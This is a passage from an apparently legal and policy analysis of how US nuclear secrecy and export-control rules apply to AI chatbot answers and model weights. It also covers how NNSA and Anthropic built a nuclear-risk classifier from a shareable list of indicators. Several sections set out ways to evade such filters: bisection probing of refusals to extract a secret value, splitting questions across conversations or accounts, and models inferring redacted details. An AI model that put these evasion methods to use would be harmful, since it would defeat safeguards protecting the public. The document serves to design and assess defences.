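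The argument is stronger for outputs than for weights. A written answer is information that a reviewer can compare with a classification guide. Weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as text, and a capable model may work out an answer that appeared nowhere in its training data. In that case the weights hold an ability to produce the information, much like a physicist's brain, which is not classified. Zhang and Henderson suggest that perhaps only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret, but someone would first have to find those weights. They leave open when the results of AI systems that can do research by themselves would become classified.

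Zhang and Henderson also think the Act may override state laws on nuclear information, because it gives the federal government control over that information and contains no clause preserving state powers. Their example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have made developers liable if a model's novel or non-public weapons information led to mass casualties. The governor vetoed the bill, so no court had to decide whether the Act overrode it.

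### Who may classify a private company's information

Since the *Progressive* case, the Department of Energy has adopted a rule that makes it harder to classify private work. Under section 1045.90 of its regulation, only the Secretary or Deputy Secretary may classify information that a private party generated without a government contract. They must do so in writing and cannot delegate the task. The department must then announce the decision in the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal. The notice need not reveal any details, and it must protect the private party's interests as well as national security.

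In 1979 the department's classification director and an assistant secretary made the decision about Morland's article. Neither official could do so under today's rule. The Secretary is unlikely to sign decisions about individual chatbot answers, which companies produce by the million. The Secretary seems more likely to sign a written decision covering a whole category of answers, or a single model before its release.

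The regulation leaves some doubt about whether an answer can be secret before the Secretary has considered it. It applies to any person, including a corporation, who generates information that might be Restricted Data, and it presumes that new information fitting the definition is classified until an official decides. An AI company's model could therefore produce a classified answer without any official having reviewed it. But under section 1045.90, the department "may" classify private information, which suggests that the information is not secret until the Secretary acts. The Act's broad definition supports the stricter reading, and the rule's requirement of a signature and a public notice supports the more lenient one. An AI company cannot safely rely on the lenient reading, because the department wrote section 1045.90 and could change it.

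### What a prosecutor would have to prove

A company does not commit a crime merely because its model writes something secret. Under the U.S. Code's *Communication of Restricted Data*, someone who discloses Restricted Data intending to injure the United States or give a foreign nation an advantage can go to prison for life. Someone who lacks that intent but has "reason to believe" the data will be used for either purpose faces up to ten years in prison and a fine of up to $50,000. An AI company that thought it was helping a student would ordinarily have neither the intent nor the reason to believe.

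Zhang and Henderson think "reason to believe" may be easier to prove than it looks. In their reading of the *Progressive* decision, the judge assumed the editors had the required state of mind once he decided the information was dangerous. AI companies have also warned publicly about their own models. Anthropic wrote in October 2024 that it was "substantially closer" to the point where models pose real risks in areas including nuclear weapons. A prosecutor could quote such statements to show that the company knew of the risks.

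But the editors of *The Progressive* knew far more than that. Warren found that officials had told them by telephone and in person, before publication, that the article contained Restricted Data and would help other countries. A company that has received only a general warning about future models doesn't know this about a particular answer to a particular user, which its staff have usually never seen. If its filter flags the conversation, an employee reads it, and the company still lets the user continue, it would find it much harder to deny that it had reason to believe the information was dangerous.

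Goodale's distinction between communicating and publishing would probably not help a chatbot company, because sending an answer to one user is communication in the ordinary sense. But having a single recipient could help the defense, because the company might reasonably believe that a particular user was a student in Ohio, whereas a magazine sells copies to everyone, including foreign governments.

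A separate offense, *42 USC 2277*, has no requirement about harm. It applies to current and former government employees, contractors and licensees, and to people who work or have worked for those contractors and licensees. They may not knowingly pass Restricted Data to an unauthorized person if they know, or have reason to believe, that it is Restricted Data. An AI company with a federal contract could be covered, but a prosecutor would struggle to show that the company "knowingly" communicated an answer that a machine wrote and sent without any employee seeing it.

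### How far free speech protects an answer

The First Amendment protects speech most strongly against government attempts to stop it in advance, known as prior restraint. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, expect courts to protect text that people use language models to create, but not to treat a model as a speaker with its own rights. They also think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. They rely partly on *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a 1990s case about an academic who wanted to publish an encryption program. The trial court treated the software as speech. The appeals court declined to say the same of object code, the version of a program that instructs a computer and is not normally read by people. Weights resemble object code in that respect, but the decision does not bind other courts, and the law on software as speech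 remains unsettled.

Outputs fit the Act's definition fairly well but have considerable constitutional protection, while weights fit it poorly but may have little such protection. Mark and Scher conclude that the government could classify AI research only if publication posed a direct, immediate and irreparable threat, and the same test would presumably apply to a chatbot's answers. The judge in the *Progressive* case thought a detailed account of the hydrogen bomb met that test; an explanation of how a power reactor works would fall far short of it.

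The First Amendment restricts the government, so a private company can have its chatbot refuse any request. Most nuclear filtering is therefore lawful whether or not the filtered answer is secret. The harder problem for a company is finding out which answers the government would consider secret.

### Why officials cannot simply tell a company

Information published openly can still be classified. Under section 1045.60 of the Department of Energy's regulation, an unauthorized release does not automatically declassify anything. If the disclosure is sufficiently authoritative or credible, a senior official will consider declassifying the information, but may decide not to. An AI model's training data can therefore contain classified information even if all of it came from public sources.

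The company also cannot ask someone with access to Restricted Data for an informal opinion. Under the department's "no comment" policy, people with that access must not confirm that information in the open literature is classified or that it is technically accurate. A comment could do more damage than the original publication, because readers would learn which of many competing claims to believe. To guard against the same risk, the managers of the Livermore experiment made the physicists communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, so that nobody could give away an answer through a facial expression.

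This problem arose in the first attempts to censor private work. In 1946 nine scientists at the University of Pennsylvania, none of whom had worked on the bomb, wrote a book about atomic energy from published sources and submitted it to the War Department. Norris Bradbury, the director of Los Alamos, saw that one chapter contained secrets. According to Wellerstein, Bradbury thought officials could ask the scientists to drop the whole topic but could not ask for narrower cuts without revealing which parts mattered. He urged the department to say only that the book did not involve the bomb project's work. His superiors instead pressed the scientists to remove the section on bomb design, and the scientists agreed.

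An AI filter that blocked only the secret facts would have the same weakness, because a patient user could find the secrets by noting where the refusals began. A company can reduce that risk by refusing whole topics, as Bradbury suggested, but then it also turns away more people with legitimate questions.

Companies can also use the department's formal review before publication. This works for a book or perhaps for a set of model weights, but an official cannot read each chatbot answer before the user receives it.

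### When harmless answers add up

Even a company that could check every answer might miss a secret spread across several of them. Classification by association, one of two ways the Department of Energy's regulation says unclassified facts can become classified together, occurs when two or more facts combine to make a classified statement. Hypothetically, one report might reveal that a factory supplies a secret project, and another that the factory ships everything to one town. A reader of both could work out the project's location, though neither report gives it.

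Classification by compilation applies to larger collections, in which many unclassified items, often similar to one another, can become classified together because of how someone selected or arranged them, or because the set is so complete. The reading list from the Livermore experiment shows why selection can matter. Reviewers can mark which paragraphs of an ordinary classified document are secret, but the regulation forbids such markings when a document is classified as a compilation. A filter that labels answers one at a time would have similar trouble locating the secret, because each answer could be unclassified on its own.

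A filter that checks only the latest question would miss someone seeking a weapon who spreads textbook questions over several weeks. One that checks the whole conversation might detect the pattern, but the user can start new conversations, open another account or switch to a competitor's chatbot. The user may also combine the answers alone, in which case the company's model never writes the secret. If the user instead asks the model to select and assemble the important points, the model does what the *Progressive* judge attributed to Morland's skill.

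The judge's reasoning is a rough guide to what a filter should look for. He was less worried by scattered speculation than by an accurate and comprehensive account that identified which ideas mattered. A filter might pay particular attention when a user asks a model to choose between competing explanations or confirm a guess, because a one-word answer can reveal more than a page of background if it tells the user which guess is right. But these signs would also catch many legitimate users, since students often ask chatbots to check their guesses, and historians and arms-control analysts routinely assemble scattered public facts.

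No published rule defines when a collection becomes secret. The presumption lists cover broad subjects and do not address combinations. A classifier may treat a document as a secret compilation only if a guide has an entry for that kind of collection. Otherwise, the department's Director of Classification usually decides. An AI company without access to the guides has to set its own limit, and cannot tell from the published rules whether that limit is too strict or too loose.

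## Where civilian and weapons knowledge overlap in enrichment, reprocessing and reactor simulation

Under the Energy Department's presumption lists, details of separating plutonium from used reactor fuel are generally unclassified, while comparable details of enriching uranium may be classified. Either process can supply the material for a bomb. An AI company that let its chatbot explain everything unclassified would therefore restrict some information about enrichment but little about plutonium separation.

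Section 1045.80 of the Code of Federal Regulations treats enrichment and reprocessing differently. Its entry for civilian power reactors excludes enrichment technology, while another entry covers reprocessing technology that does not reveal classified production rates or inventories. General descriptions and theory of enrichment are still presumed open, so anyone may explain that a centrifuge spins uranium gas to separate heavier atoms from lighter ones. But details of the "critical steps or components" in producing nuclear material are presumed to be Restricted Data, which for enrichment would include the parts that are hardest to get right.

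Reprocessing produces nuclear material too, so its critical steps seem to fall under both the secret entry and the open one. The regulation has no rule for such conflicts. Reviewers presumably follow the entry that mentions reprocessing, unless a classification guide requires otherwise.

### Why reprocessing became public and enrichment did not

The regulation does not explain the difference, but the history of the two technologies suggests several reasons. Both were secret until the mid-1950s. In August 1955, at a United Nations conference in Geneva on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, American and French scientists presented the chemistry of reprocessing to delegates from dozens of countries. Governments expected power stations to run largely on recycled plutonium one day, and a civilian industry would need the chemistry. The information in those papers could not be made secret again,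 and the department's criterion on widely known information now counts against trying.

Enrichment research, by contrast, became more secret. By 1960 centrifuges had improved enough that American officials worried a small country might build a cheap enrichment plant, and the United States persuaded West Germany and the Netherlands to classify their centrifuge research. The United States was also the main seller of enriched uranium outside the Soviet bloc, so secrecy protected its sales too. The department's rules would no longer allow protecting a business as a reason for secrecy.

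There is also a reasonable policy case for treating reprocessing and enrichment differently. A reprocessing plant needs used fuel from a reactor, and reactors are hard to hide. The fuel is so radioactive that workers must handle it remotely behind heavy shielding. Governments can therefore watch the reactors, the fuel and the specialized equipment, and rely less on keeping the chemistry secret. A centrifuge plant can start from natural uranium, fits inside an ordinary industrial building and uses little electricity. Because governments have fewer outward signs to watch for, keeping the technology secret matters more.

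Neither policy has worked especially well. In the 1970s A. Q. Khan, a metallurgist working for a Dutch contractor, copied secret centrifuge designs and took them to Pakistan. India tested a nuclear device in 1974 with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. North Korea later separated the plutonium for its first tests using chemistry that other governments had published decades earlier. The North Korean case is the clearest warning for filter designers because the chemistry was unclassified and still good enough for a weapons program.

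### Controls on unclassified nuclear information

Governments restrict some nuclear information that they have not classified. One American category is Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information, or UCNI, which Congress created in the early 1980s by amending the Atomic Energy Act, because it feared terrorist attacks on nuclear defense sites. According to the Department of Energy's *Identification and Protection of Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information* (2008), UCNI includes only government information about atomic energy defense programs. The information must also concern at least one of the following:

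- the design of facilities that produce or use special nuclear material;
- the security measures that protect those facilities, or nuclear material inside them or in transit;
- nuclear weapons or their components, if the information was once Restricted Data.

Finally, officials must reasonably expect that releasing the information would do significant harm by making it significantly more likely that someone will illegally produce a nuclear weapon or steal, divert or sabotage nuclear materials, equipment or facilities. Under these rules, officials can still restrict publication of a declassified fact about weapon design. A separate category, Safeguards Information, protects similar security details at commercial plants.

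UCNI cannot include anything already widely available. When the department revised the rules, one commenter worried about a determined wrongdoer who asks a librarian to track down an old report. The department replied that a report anyone can find in a library, with or without help, cannot be UCNI, and it took the same view of documents that people can find with ordinary internet searches. A chatbot trained on public web pages will therefore rarely have any UCNI to reveal. The more likely problem is that a contractor pastes a controlled document into a chatbot to get a summary, and so gives it to a company that may have no right to see it. A filter could catch many such cases by looking for the marking that reviewers put on these documents.

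Part 810 matters much more for AI. This part of the Code of Federal Regulations governs giving nuclear technology and assistance to foreign persons, and it applies to unclassified information. Its definition of technology includes blueprints, computer codes and "assistance," which can take the form of instruction, training, working knowledge or consulting. An American engineer could break the rules just by giving advice over the telephone.

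Under a Part 810 general authorization, an exporter can go ahead without applying, though it usually has to report the activity afterward. Most general authorizations are for work with countries on a published list. The Department of Energy's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore to the list in November 2025, and Thailand followed in June 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *U.S. Quietly Clears Nuclear Tech Exports to Thailand*. Activities not covered by a general authorization require a specific authorization, which the Secretary of Energy grants case by case with the State Department's agreement.

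An export in this sense need not cross a border. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* gives the example of someone who discloses reactor technology to a Chinese citizen in the United States, which counts as an export to China and which lawyers call a deemed export. Permanent residents of the United States and people with asylum are exempt, so an American company may be free to give technical help to a Chinese student who has a green card but need permission to give the same help to one who doesn't.

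Other countries have similar rules because the main suppliers of nuclear technology coordinate them. These suppliers formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's 1974 nuclear test, and it now has 48 member governments. Its guidelines call for particular restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing plants, equipment and technology. They are not binding law, so each government applies them through its own licensing system. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses exports of equipment and material under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export and Import of Nuclear Equipment and Material*, while the Department of Energy controls the related technology through Part 810. The department's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2015) revised Part 810, partly to bring it into line with international nonproliferation norms.

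### Enrichment

Most people with a civilian interest in enrichment never need to know how to build a centrifuge. A fuel buyer at a power company needs to know how much enrichment to order and what it will cost. A reactor designer may need to know who can supply fuel with more uranium-235 than usual. Inspectors and arms-control analysts estimate what a known plant could produce. These people can answer most of their questions using published theory and trade data.

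The same machines can make reactor fuel and weapons material, so an analyst's calculation of what a plant could produce is useful both to a government planning a weapons program and to one trying to detect it. But that calculation is far from enough to build a plant, and the secret details mostly concern building and running the machines.

Engineers who build enrichment plants for civilian customers do need those details, and the government can share them. Under Part 725 of the Code of Federal Regulations, companies can obtain permits to see certain categories of Restricted Data, though never Top Secret information or anything about weapon design. In return, a permit holder must agree to license any resulting enrichment inventions to the government at reasonable royalties. The company's cleared staff can read the data only in approved places, which do not include public chatbots. An AI company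 that declined to discuss the critical parts of a centrifuge would therefore do little harm to this industry, because the industry's engineers could not lawfully include Restricted Data in their questions anyway.

In 2001 the Energy Department used its power over privately generated information to classify parts of a laser enrichment process developed by Silex Systems, an Australian company. This is a rare example of the government restricting private work, as it tried to do with *The Progressive*, and it involved enrichment, the field where the department has most consistently favored secrecy.

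Part 810 covers enrichment technology that is neither classified nor public. Sharing it with any foreign country or national requires a specific authorization, even if the recipient is in Canada or France. The rule also covers separating the isotopes of other elements if the process could be applied, directly or indirectly, to uranium or plutonium. Hospitals and research laboratories use separated isotopes of many elements, so a company that makes them may need the Secretary of Energy's permission to explain its process to a foreign partner, even if it never handles uranium. A filter that looked only for the word "uranium" would miss questions about these processes, but flagging all isotope separation would also flag many medical questions.

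### Reprocessing

People have more everyday reasons to ask detailed questions about reprocessing. Companies such as Oklo want to recycle used fuel in the United States, where President Carter indefinitely deferred commercial reprocessing in 1977. Waste planners need to know what is left after the uranium and plutonium are removed. Chemists who extract medical isotopes from irradiated targets do similar work on a much smaller scale.

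A weapons program would reprocess spent fuel to obtain plutonium. Plutonium from power-station fuel is less convenient for weapons than plutonium from a reactor run to produce weapons material, but the chemistry of separating it is much the same. That chemistry is generally unclassified, so secrecy rules do little to distinguish someone planning waste management from someone trying to build a bomb.

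Part 810 goes further by requiring a specific authorization to share non-public reprocessing technology with any foreign recipient, as it does for enrichment. Whether it covers some related activities depends on their purpose. It doesn't apply to transporting or storing used fuel unless the work is related to reprocessing or to separating special nuclear material. It also doesn't apply to examining irradiated fuel, as the engineer with the swelling pellets did, unless the examination is part of a reprocessing program. In both cases, the same technical question can come up in work that Part 810 covers and in work that it doesn't. A regulator can ask an applicant what the program is for and check the answer, but a chatbot has only what the user chooses to tell it.

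Part 810 does not cover extracting radioactive isotopes for medicine if the process involves no special nuclear material. Producers who extract molybdenum-99 from enriched uranium targets have a general authorization, provided that they do not also recover and purify the uranium or use significant components relevant to reprocessing reactor fuel. This distinction is finer than any in the presumption lists, and it might be a useful model for a filter because it depends on what the chemist recovers and with what equipment. Such a filter would allow a question about extracting the molybdenum but might flag a follow-up about purifying the leftover uranium for review.

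The strictest unclassified category, sensitive nuclear technology, is harder to copy. It covers non-public information that is "important" to designing, building or running an enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water plant. (Heavy water contains a heavier kind of hydrogen, and some reactors that use it can run on natural uranium.) The Department of Energy decides what is important by considering the knowledge, facilities and programs that the receiving country already has. The same paragraph could therefore be sensitive if it went to a country that has never run such a plant, but not if it went to France. An AI company rarely knows where an answer will end up, so it would have to assume the least experienced recipient and withhold more than the government would.

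Unclassified Controlled Nuclear Information (UCNI) has a small role here. Unpublished design details of the government plants where the United States separated plutonium for its weapons could qualify. Details of a commercial plant in France could not, because UCNI consists of American government information.

### Reactor simulation

Reactor engineers use transport codes to calculate how neutrons move through fuel, coolant and shielding, and burnup codes to calculate how the fuel changes over months or years as uranium is used up and other elements, including plutonium, build up. Operators use these codes to decide when to replace fuel and to show regulators that a reactor is safe. Hospital physicists use transport codes to work out radiation doses, and nuclear engineering students study both types of code in their courses.

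Many modern transport codes are based on the Monte Carlo method, which follows simulated neutrons one at a time. Scientists at Los Alamos developed it partly to study chain reactions in bombs. A burnup code can also estimate how much plutonium a reactor has made. International inspectors use that calculation to check a government's declarations, and a government that wanted plutonium would use it to plan production.

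Part 810's definition of technical data includes computer codes that can "directly or indirectly affect the production of special nuclear material," which is broad enough to cover much reactor software. According to the Department of Energy, about 10% of the organizations affected by Part 810 are small businesses, and their requests for authorization often involve computer codes. Those businesses reported needing up to 40 hours of legal help with a first application.

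Access rules differ between simulation codes. Los Alamos develops MCNP, probably the best-known Monte Carlo transport code. A center at Oak Ridge National Laboratory distributes it, along with Oak Ridge's own SCALE package, to people who apply for a license and pass an export-control check. The Nuclear Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body in Paris, runs a similar service for its member countries. But anyone can download OpenMC and its source code. OpenMC is a transport code that began at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and can also do burnup calculations.

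Open-source codes weaken the case for a filter that treats reactor simulation as suspicious in itself, because refusing to help a student fix an OpenMC input file would not keep the program from anyone. A chatbot could still make a difference by giving advice that the software does not provide, such as which reactor to model, which assumptions matter and whether the output makes sense. Most people who ask for that help are engineers or students. A request to maximize a reactor's plutonium output without inspectors noticing is a much stronger reason for concern than the use of a particular code.

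Researchers who publish reactor data have had to make their own judgments about misuse. Price, Riva and colleagues (2026), in *CTF4Nuclear*, released a benchmark for machine-learning programs that predict how reactors behave. Full simulations can take hours or days, which is too slow for operators who need to know what is happening in the core now, so the hope is that a trained model can give a good approximation quickly. The benchmark has datasets from five systems:

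- a molten-salt reactor;
- a small reactor cooled by heat pipes;
- liquid metal flowing through part of a fusion machine;
- a research reactor;
- a test loop that imitates reactor heating.

In the first results, which cover only the molten-salt reactor, just one of the 18 methods listed had a higher average score than assuming that the reactor would stay as it was last observed.

Price and colleagues put no safeguards on the release. In a checklist attached to the paper, they called the work benign and wrote that they "don't see high-risk for misuse or dual use at this time." They reasoned that the reactor concepts are designed only to produce energy. This reasoning is weak because commercial reactors produce plutonium as a byproduct whatever their designers intended, which is why the Department of Energy applies Part 810 to them.

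The conclusion still looks right, but for a reason that isn't on the checklist. The datasets record quantities such as temperature, coolant flow, power and neutron levels during disturbances, such as when an operator moves the control rods. None of the quantities listed in the paper tracks changes in the fuel's composition, which someone interested in plutonium would want to know. A reviewer who looked at the variables would therefore reach a firmer judgment than one who looked at the reactor's purpose. Checking which quantities are involved would also help a filter, since a question about a power reactor can concern either its temperature or its plutonium.

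### What counts as public

Much of what people ask about enrichment, reprocessing and simulation is exempt from Part 810 because it is already public. The rules exempt "publicly available information," meaning information in any form that the public can generally get without restriction. They also exempt publicly available technology, such as published designs, and the results of fundamental research, meaning science and engineering research whose results are ordinarily published. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines similarly exempt information in the public domain and basic scientific research.

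In an example from the Department of Energy, a university models a new reactor design with a foreign-owned corporation and will publish all its results. This is fundamental research, so Part 810 does not apply. It may apply if the corporation gains the right to review the results and remove trade secrets, or if the project expands into reprocessing. *Publicly Available Information*, a Stony Brook University guide for researchers, warns that fundamental-research protections do not automatically cover a project's software and data. A foreign student may be free to read and publish the results of a simulation but need permission to run the program that produced them.

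Explanations of public information are a harder case. If an American company gives a foreign customer a seminar based entirely on documents in a regulator's public database, the Department of Energy considers the documents exempt but warns that interpretation or analysis of them "may be subject to Part 810" if the analysis is not itself public. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) explicitly excluded from public information any "technical embellishment, enhancement, explanation or interpretation" that was not itself public. The current definition omits that wording, but the department's guidance keeps the idea.

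Explaining public documents is most of what a chatbot does. If a foreign user asks a model to explain a published paper on reprocessing and say which of its methods would suit a small plant, the advice may not be exempt even though the paper is. A strict reading of the guidance could also cover an American professor who helps a foreign student understand the same paper during office hours. The department probably doesn't intend that, and the guidance doesn't bind it as a formal interpretation by its general counsel would. But the guidance gives AI companies no clear point at which explaining a public document becomes technical assistance.

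### Whether an answer to a foreign user is an export

AI companies have users all over the world, and Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* argues that sending an answer abroad can be an export. The article covers two other sets of American rules, one for military technology and one for "dual-use" technology, which has both civilian and military applications. Both define controlled information by what it is useful for, whether a person or a machine wrote it. The Law Reform Institute, working with a specialist in the military rules, asked models from four leading American developers straightforward questions about several categories of military equipment. Every model gave information that would probably be controlled in at least one category. The testers did not build anything to check the answers, so the result shows that models can produce controlled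 types of information but gives much less evidence of how useful that information would be.

According to Just Security, when one company both builds a model and gives users access to it, that company is probably the exporter, because the user is the recipient and nobody else controls what the system sends. Civil liability for export violations can be strict, so the company may be liable even if a user tricked the model into answering. The exemptions for published information may not help much, because a model can combine public facts into something that no source contained, and an answer sent to one person is not a publication.

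Part 810's definition of public information is loose enough that a company could argue its chatbot's answer is generally accessible to the public, since anyone can open an account and ask the same question. The problem with this argument is that it would allow a company to free any controlled information from the rules simply by letting its chatbot reveal it.

In June 2026 the Commerce Department, which runs the dual-use rules, went further and treated access to a model as an export. It ordered Anthropic to obtain a license before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, after reports that researchers had found a way around the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. The order covered foreign users everywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*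 (2026), Anthropic said it could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone. Two weeks later Commerce exempted certain trusted partners from the Mythos restriction. *Your AI Vendor's Export License Just Became a National Security Liability* (Lee, Ramsden and Loring, 2026) reports that the department lifted the controls after nearly three weeks.

The legal basis for the order was doubtful. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 saying that using software remotely, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown also pointed to a bill in Congress that would give Commerce power over remote access, which would be unnecessary if Commerce already had that power. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objected that the dual-use rules treat showing technology to a foreigner in the United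 States as an export only if the technology is "released," and someone who types a question into Fable never sees the model's weights or code. Commerce could answer that users can copy a model's abilities by training another model on huge numbers of its answers. But the same rules exempt object code, even though an engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it.

These objections are much weaker when the supposed export is a particular answer, because the user plainly receives the answer and no one has to show that the model was released. According to Harvard Law Review, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein suggested that individual outputs might count as technology if they contain information necessary to develop a controlled item. The June order did not rely on this theory, since it restricted the models themselves and identified no controlled items that their answers would help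 to develop.

The theory fits Part 810 better than it fits the dual-use rules. Part 810 controls assistance, including instruction and consulting, and a chatbot that helps a foreign engineer fix a reprocessing plant does what a consultant does. If the help goes beyond public information, it seems not to matter that a machine gave it. A company could still argue that "assistance" implies a person who knows what they are doing and for whom. The department's published guidance does not settle the point. Its latest dated questions and answers are from April 2019, before chatbots of this kind existed.

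Companies would struggle to follow even a clear rule, because the law depends on the user's nationality and residence status, which people can easily misstate, and on whether the answer is already public, which can take an expert hours to determine. According to Just Security, blanket restrictions are unworkable because the military and dual-use rules cover so many fields that a chatbot obeying them would be useless for much ordinary engineering. This objection is weaker for the strictest parts of Part 810. Few people outside the industry need unpublished details of enrichment or reprocessing plants, so a company could withhold them from everyone, whatever their nationality, and its chatbot would be only slightly less useful. Withholding everything Part 810 covers about power reactors would reduce its usefulness far more.

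### How the rules apply to typical requests

The table shows how four kinds of request would probably be treated, assuming that the user is foreign and that an AI answer can count as an export. The two middle columns cover the American rules on unclassified information. The last column covers the Nuclear Suppliers Group guidelines, which apply only through national law.

| Request | Classification | UCNI | Part 810 | Supplier guidelines |
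|---|---|---|---|---|
| General theory, such as how enrichment or reprocessing works | Presumed unclassified | Does not apply | Exempt if the answer stays within public information | Exempt if in the public domain |
| Coursework, such as simulating a published power-reactor design | Presumed unclassified | Does not apply | Usually exempt as public information or fundamental research, but the software may need its own permission | Exempt if public or basic research |
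| Facility-specific design, such as the unpublished layout of a particular plant | Enrichment details may be Restricted Data; reprocessing details are generally unclassified | Possible for US government defense facilities | Specific authorization for enrichment and reprocessing; general authorization for most power-reactor technology if the country is listed | Needs government approval, with special restraint for enrichment and reprocessing |
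| Process troubleshooting, such as why a plant is underperforming | Same as for design | Possible if the answer draws on controlled government information | Same as for design, because advice counts as assistance; some safety help for existing reactors has its own general authorization | Same as for design if the advice transfers controlled technology |

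## Turning classified criteria into a list that companies may use

AI companies cannot tell from the published rules which details matter most for weapons. In 2025 NNSA, the Energy Department's nuclear weapons agency, gave Anthropic a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are topics and technical details that help distinguish concerning conversations from benign ones. Anthropic used the list to build a filter for Claude.

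### Why neither side could hand over what it had

Anthropic could not have shown NNSA's classification guides to engineers without clearances. This ruled out the simplest method, which was for NNSA to share the guides and let the company flag whatever they covered. Anthropic also had a duty to protect its users' data, which was a reason not to send their nuclear conversations to NNSA for experts to label. Anthropic wrote that this information-sharing problem was harder to solve than any of the technical work.

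A precise list would also be risky to store. Like the Livermore physicists' reading list, it would show a weapons designer where to look, even if each entry were unclassified. Once a company's engineers could open the file, a thief or a careless employee could leak it.

Even if nobody leaked the list, an outsider could also learn secrets quickly by probing the finished filter. Suppose one indicator were a secret number, the outsider had narrowed it to 1,024 candidates, and the chatbot refused any message that contained the right one. The outsider could paste in half the candidates, see whether the chatbot refused, and repeat the test on whichever half must contain the number. Ten messages would be enough. Refusing the whole topic would defeat this search, and so would silently flagging conversations for review, but with flagging the user would still get the answers.

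### From secret tests to a shareable list

The list grew out of the red teaming that NNSA began in April 2024. Its experts tested Claude 3 Sonnet and then Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that Axios reported would run through February 2025. They worked in a top secret environment because the questions can be as revealing as the answers. To test whether a model can produce a secret, an expert has to ask about it and then judge whether the answer is right. On Anthropic's ordinary service, the company's computers would have received both. In the secure environment, the experts could ask what they liked, and officials could review anything they wanted to pass on to the company.

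Anthropic did not disclose the findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether Claude 3 Sonnet could provide dangerous information, or whether the indicators are based on the model's answers or on weapons experts' general concerns.

After a year of testing, NNSA and Anthropic began working on defenses. NNSA used what it had learned to write a list of the indicators at a classification level it could share with Anthropic's staff. Marina Favaro, who leads Anthropic's national security policy work, called the list "controlled but not classified." Engineers without clearances can therefore use it, but the company cannot publish it.

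"Controlled" could mean several things. Federal agencies use the label Controlled Unclassified Information for unclassified material that a law, regulation or government policy requires them to protect. Its categories include UCNI and export-controlled information. Neither NNSA nor Anthropic appears to have said which category the list belongs to. If export controls apply, Anthropic might need the government's permission to let a foreign engineer on its staff read the list.

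To test the classifier, NNSA supplied invented example prompts, Anthropic used them to generate hundreds more, and NNSA compared the classifier's scores with the labels it expected. This let NNSA judge the classifier without seeing users' conversations and let Anthropic improve it without seeing the classified criteria.

### What a list loses when officials clean it up

Before officials can share classified criteria with companies, they have to remove or blur details that reveal too much. Those details are often the ones that best separate a weapons question from a civilian one, so the shared list tends to be less precise than the original.

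Suppose a classified guide lists a secret feature of submarine reactors. If officials leave it off the shareable list, the filter will miss a user who asks about it, and nobody at the company will know about the gap. Officials could instead replace the feature with the broader entry "submarine reactors." The filter would then flag that user, but also naval historians and engineering students.

Officials could also keep the exact entry but surround it with harmless decoys, so that a reader could not tell which entries mattered. The decoys would cause additional false alarms. Officials could also round any numerical limits. Rounding toward caution would flag more benign conversations, while rounding the other way would miss some concerning ones.

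Removing the reasons behind an entry can cause both false alarms and misses. An engineer who knows that a feature matters, but not why, may flag a question that mentions it only in passing and miss one that describes it in other words.

NNSA has not said which of these methods it used, if any. A coarse list can still produce a finer filter, because the filter is an AI system and may apply some general knowledge of physics. For example, a capable model given the entry "submarine reactors" might work out that a question about steam pressure is harmless.

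But the same ability makes a blurred list less safe to share. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Security Governance* (Case Lackner and Kara, 2025) summarizes discussions between AI developers and nuclear security experts, who worried that AI models could help attackers by "filling in" redactions in public documents about nuclear facilities. A model might also be able to guess what officials had removed from a list of indicators. As models improve, agencies may have to blur their lists more heavily, which could make the filters built from them worse.

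### Other ways to use secret criteria

NNSA and Anthropic could have divided the work differently. The table compares their method with four alternatives.

| Method | Who sees the secret criteria | Who sees users' conversations | What could leak | What can be audited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareable list, as NNSA and Anthropic used | NNSA; company staff see a cleaned-up version | The company | The list itself, or parts of it through probing of the filter | NNSA can check test results; the public cannot check the list |
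| Cleared company staff | NNSA and a few employees | The company | Hints in the changes those employees make | Cleared inspectors can compare the filter with the criteria |
| Government-run classifier that returns only a label | NNSA | The company and NNSA | Users' conversations to the government; the criteria, gradually, through the labels | Cleared inspectors can check everything; the company can check only the labels |
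| Secret test of a filter built on public criteria | NNSA | The company | A little about the test, through repeated scores | Anyone can check the public criteria, but only cleared people can check the test |
| Public criteria alone | NNSA, which takes no part | The company | Nothing secret from the government | Anyone can check the criteria, but not whether they match the secret ones |

Some AI companies already employ people with security clearances. Engadget's *OpenAI partners with US National Laboratories on research and nuclear weapon safety* reported that cleared OpenAI researchers would review how the laboratories used the company's models and advise on AI safety. Building a public filter is a different job, but people with the right clearances could in principle read the guides and check such a filter for gaps.

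If the employees fixed the gaps by adding what they had learned to the filter, it might contain Restricted Data, in which case the company could no longer run it on ordinary servers or let uncleared colleagues maintain it. Cleared employees would therefore be more useful as reviewers than as builders. They could propose unclassified changes and ask NNSA to approve each one, although their colleagues might still learn something from those changes.

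**A government-run classifier.** NNSA could keep the criteria on its own computers, receive conversations from the company and return only "concerning" or "benign." This method could be the most accurate because nobody would have to make the criteria vaguer. In June, NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment for Secret/Restricted Data, built with Amazon Web Services. The environment shows that secret nuclear data can be stored on a modern cloud system, though NNSA did not present it as a way to screen chatbots.

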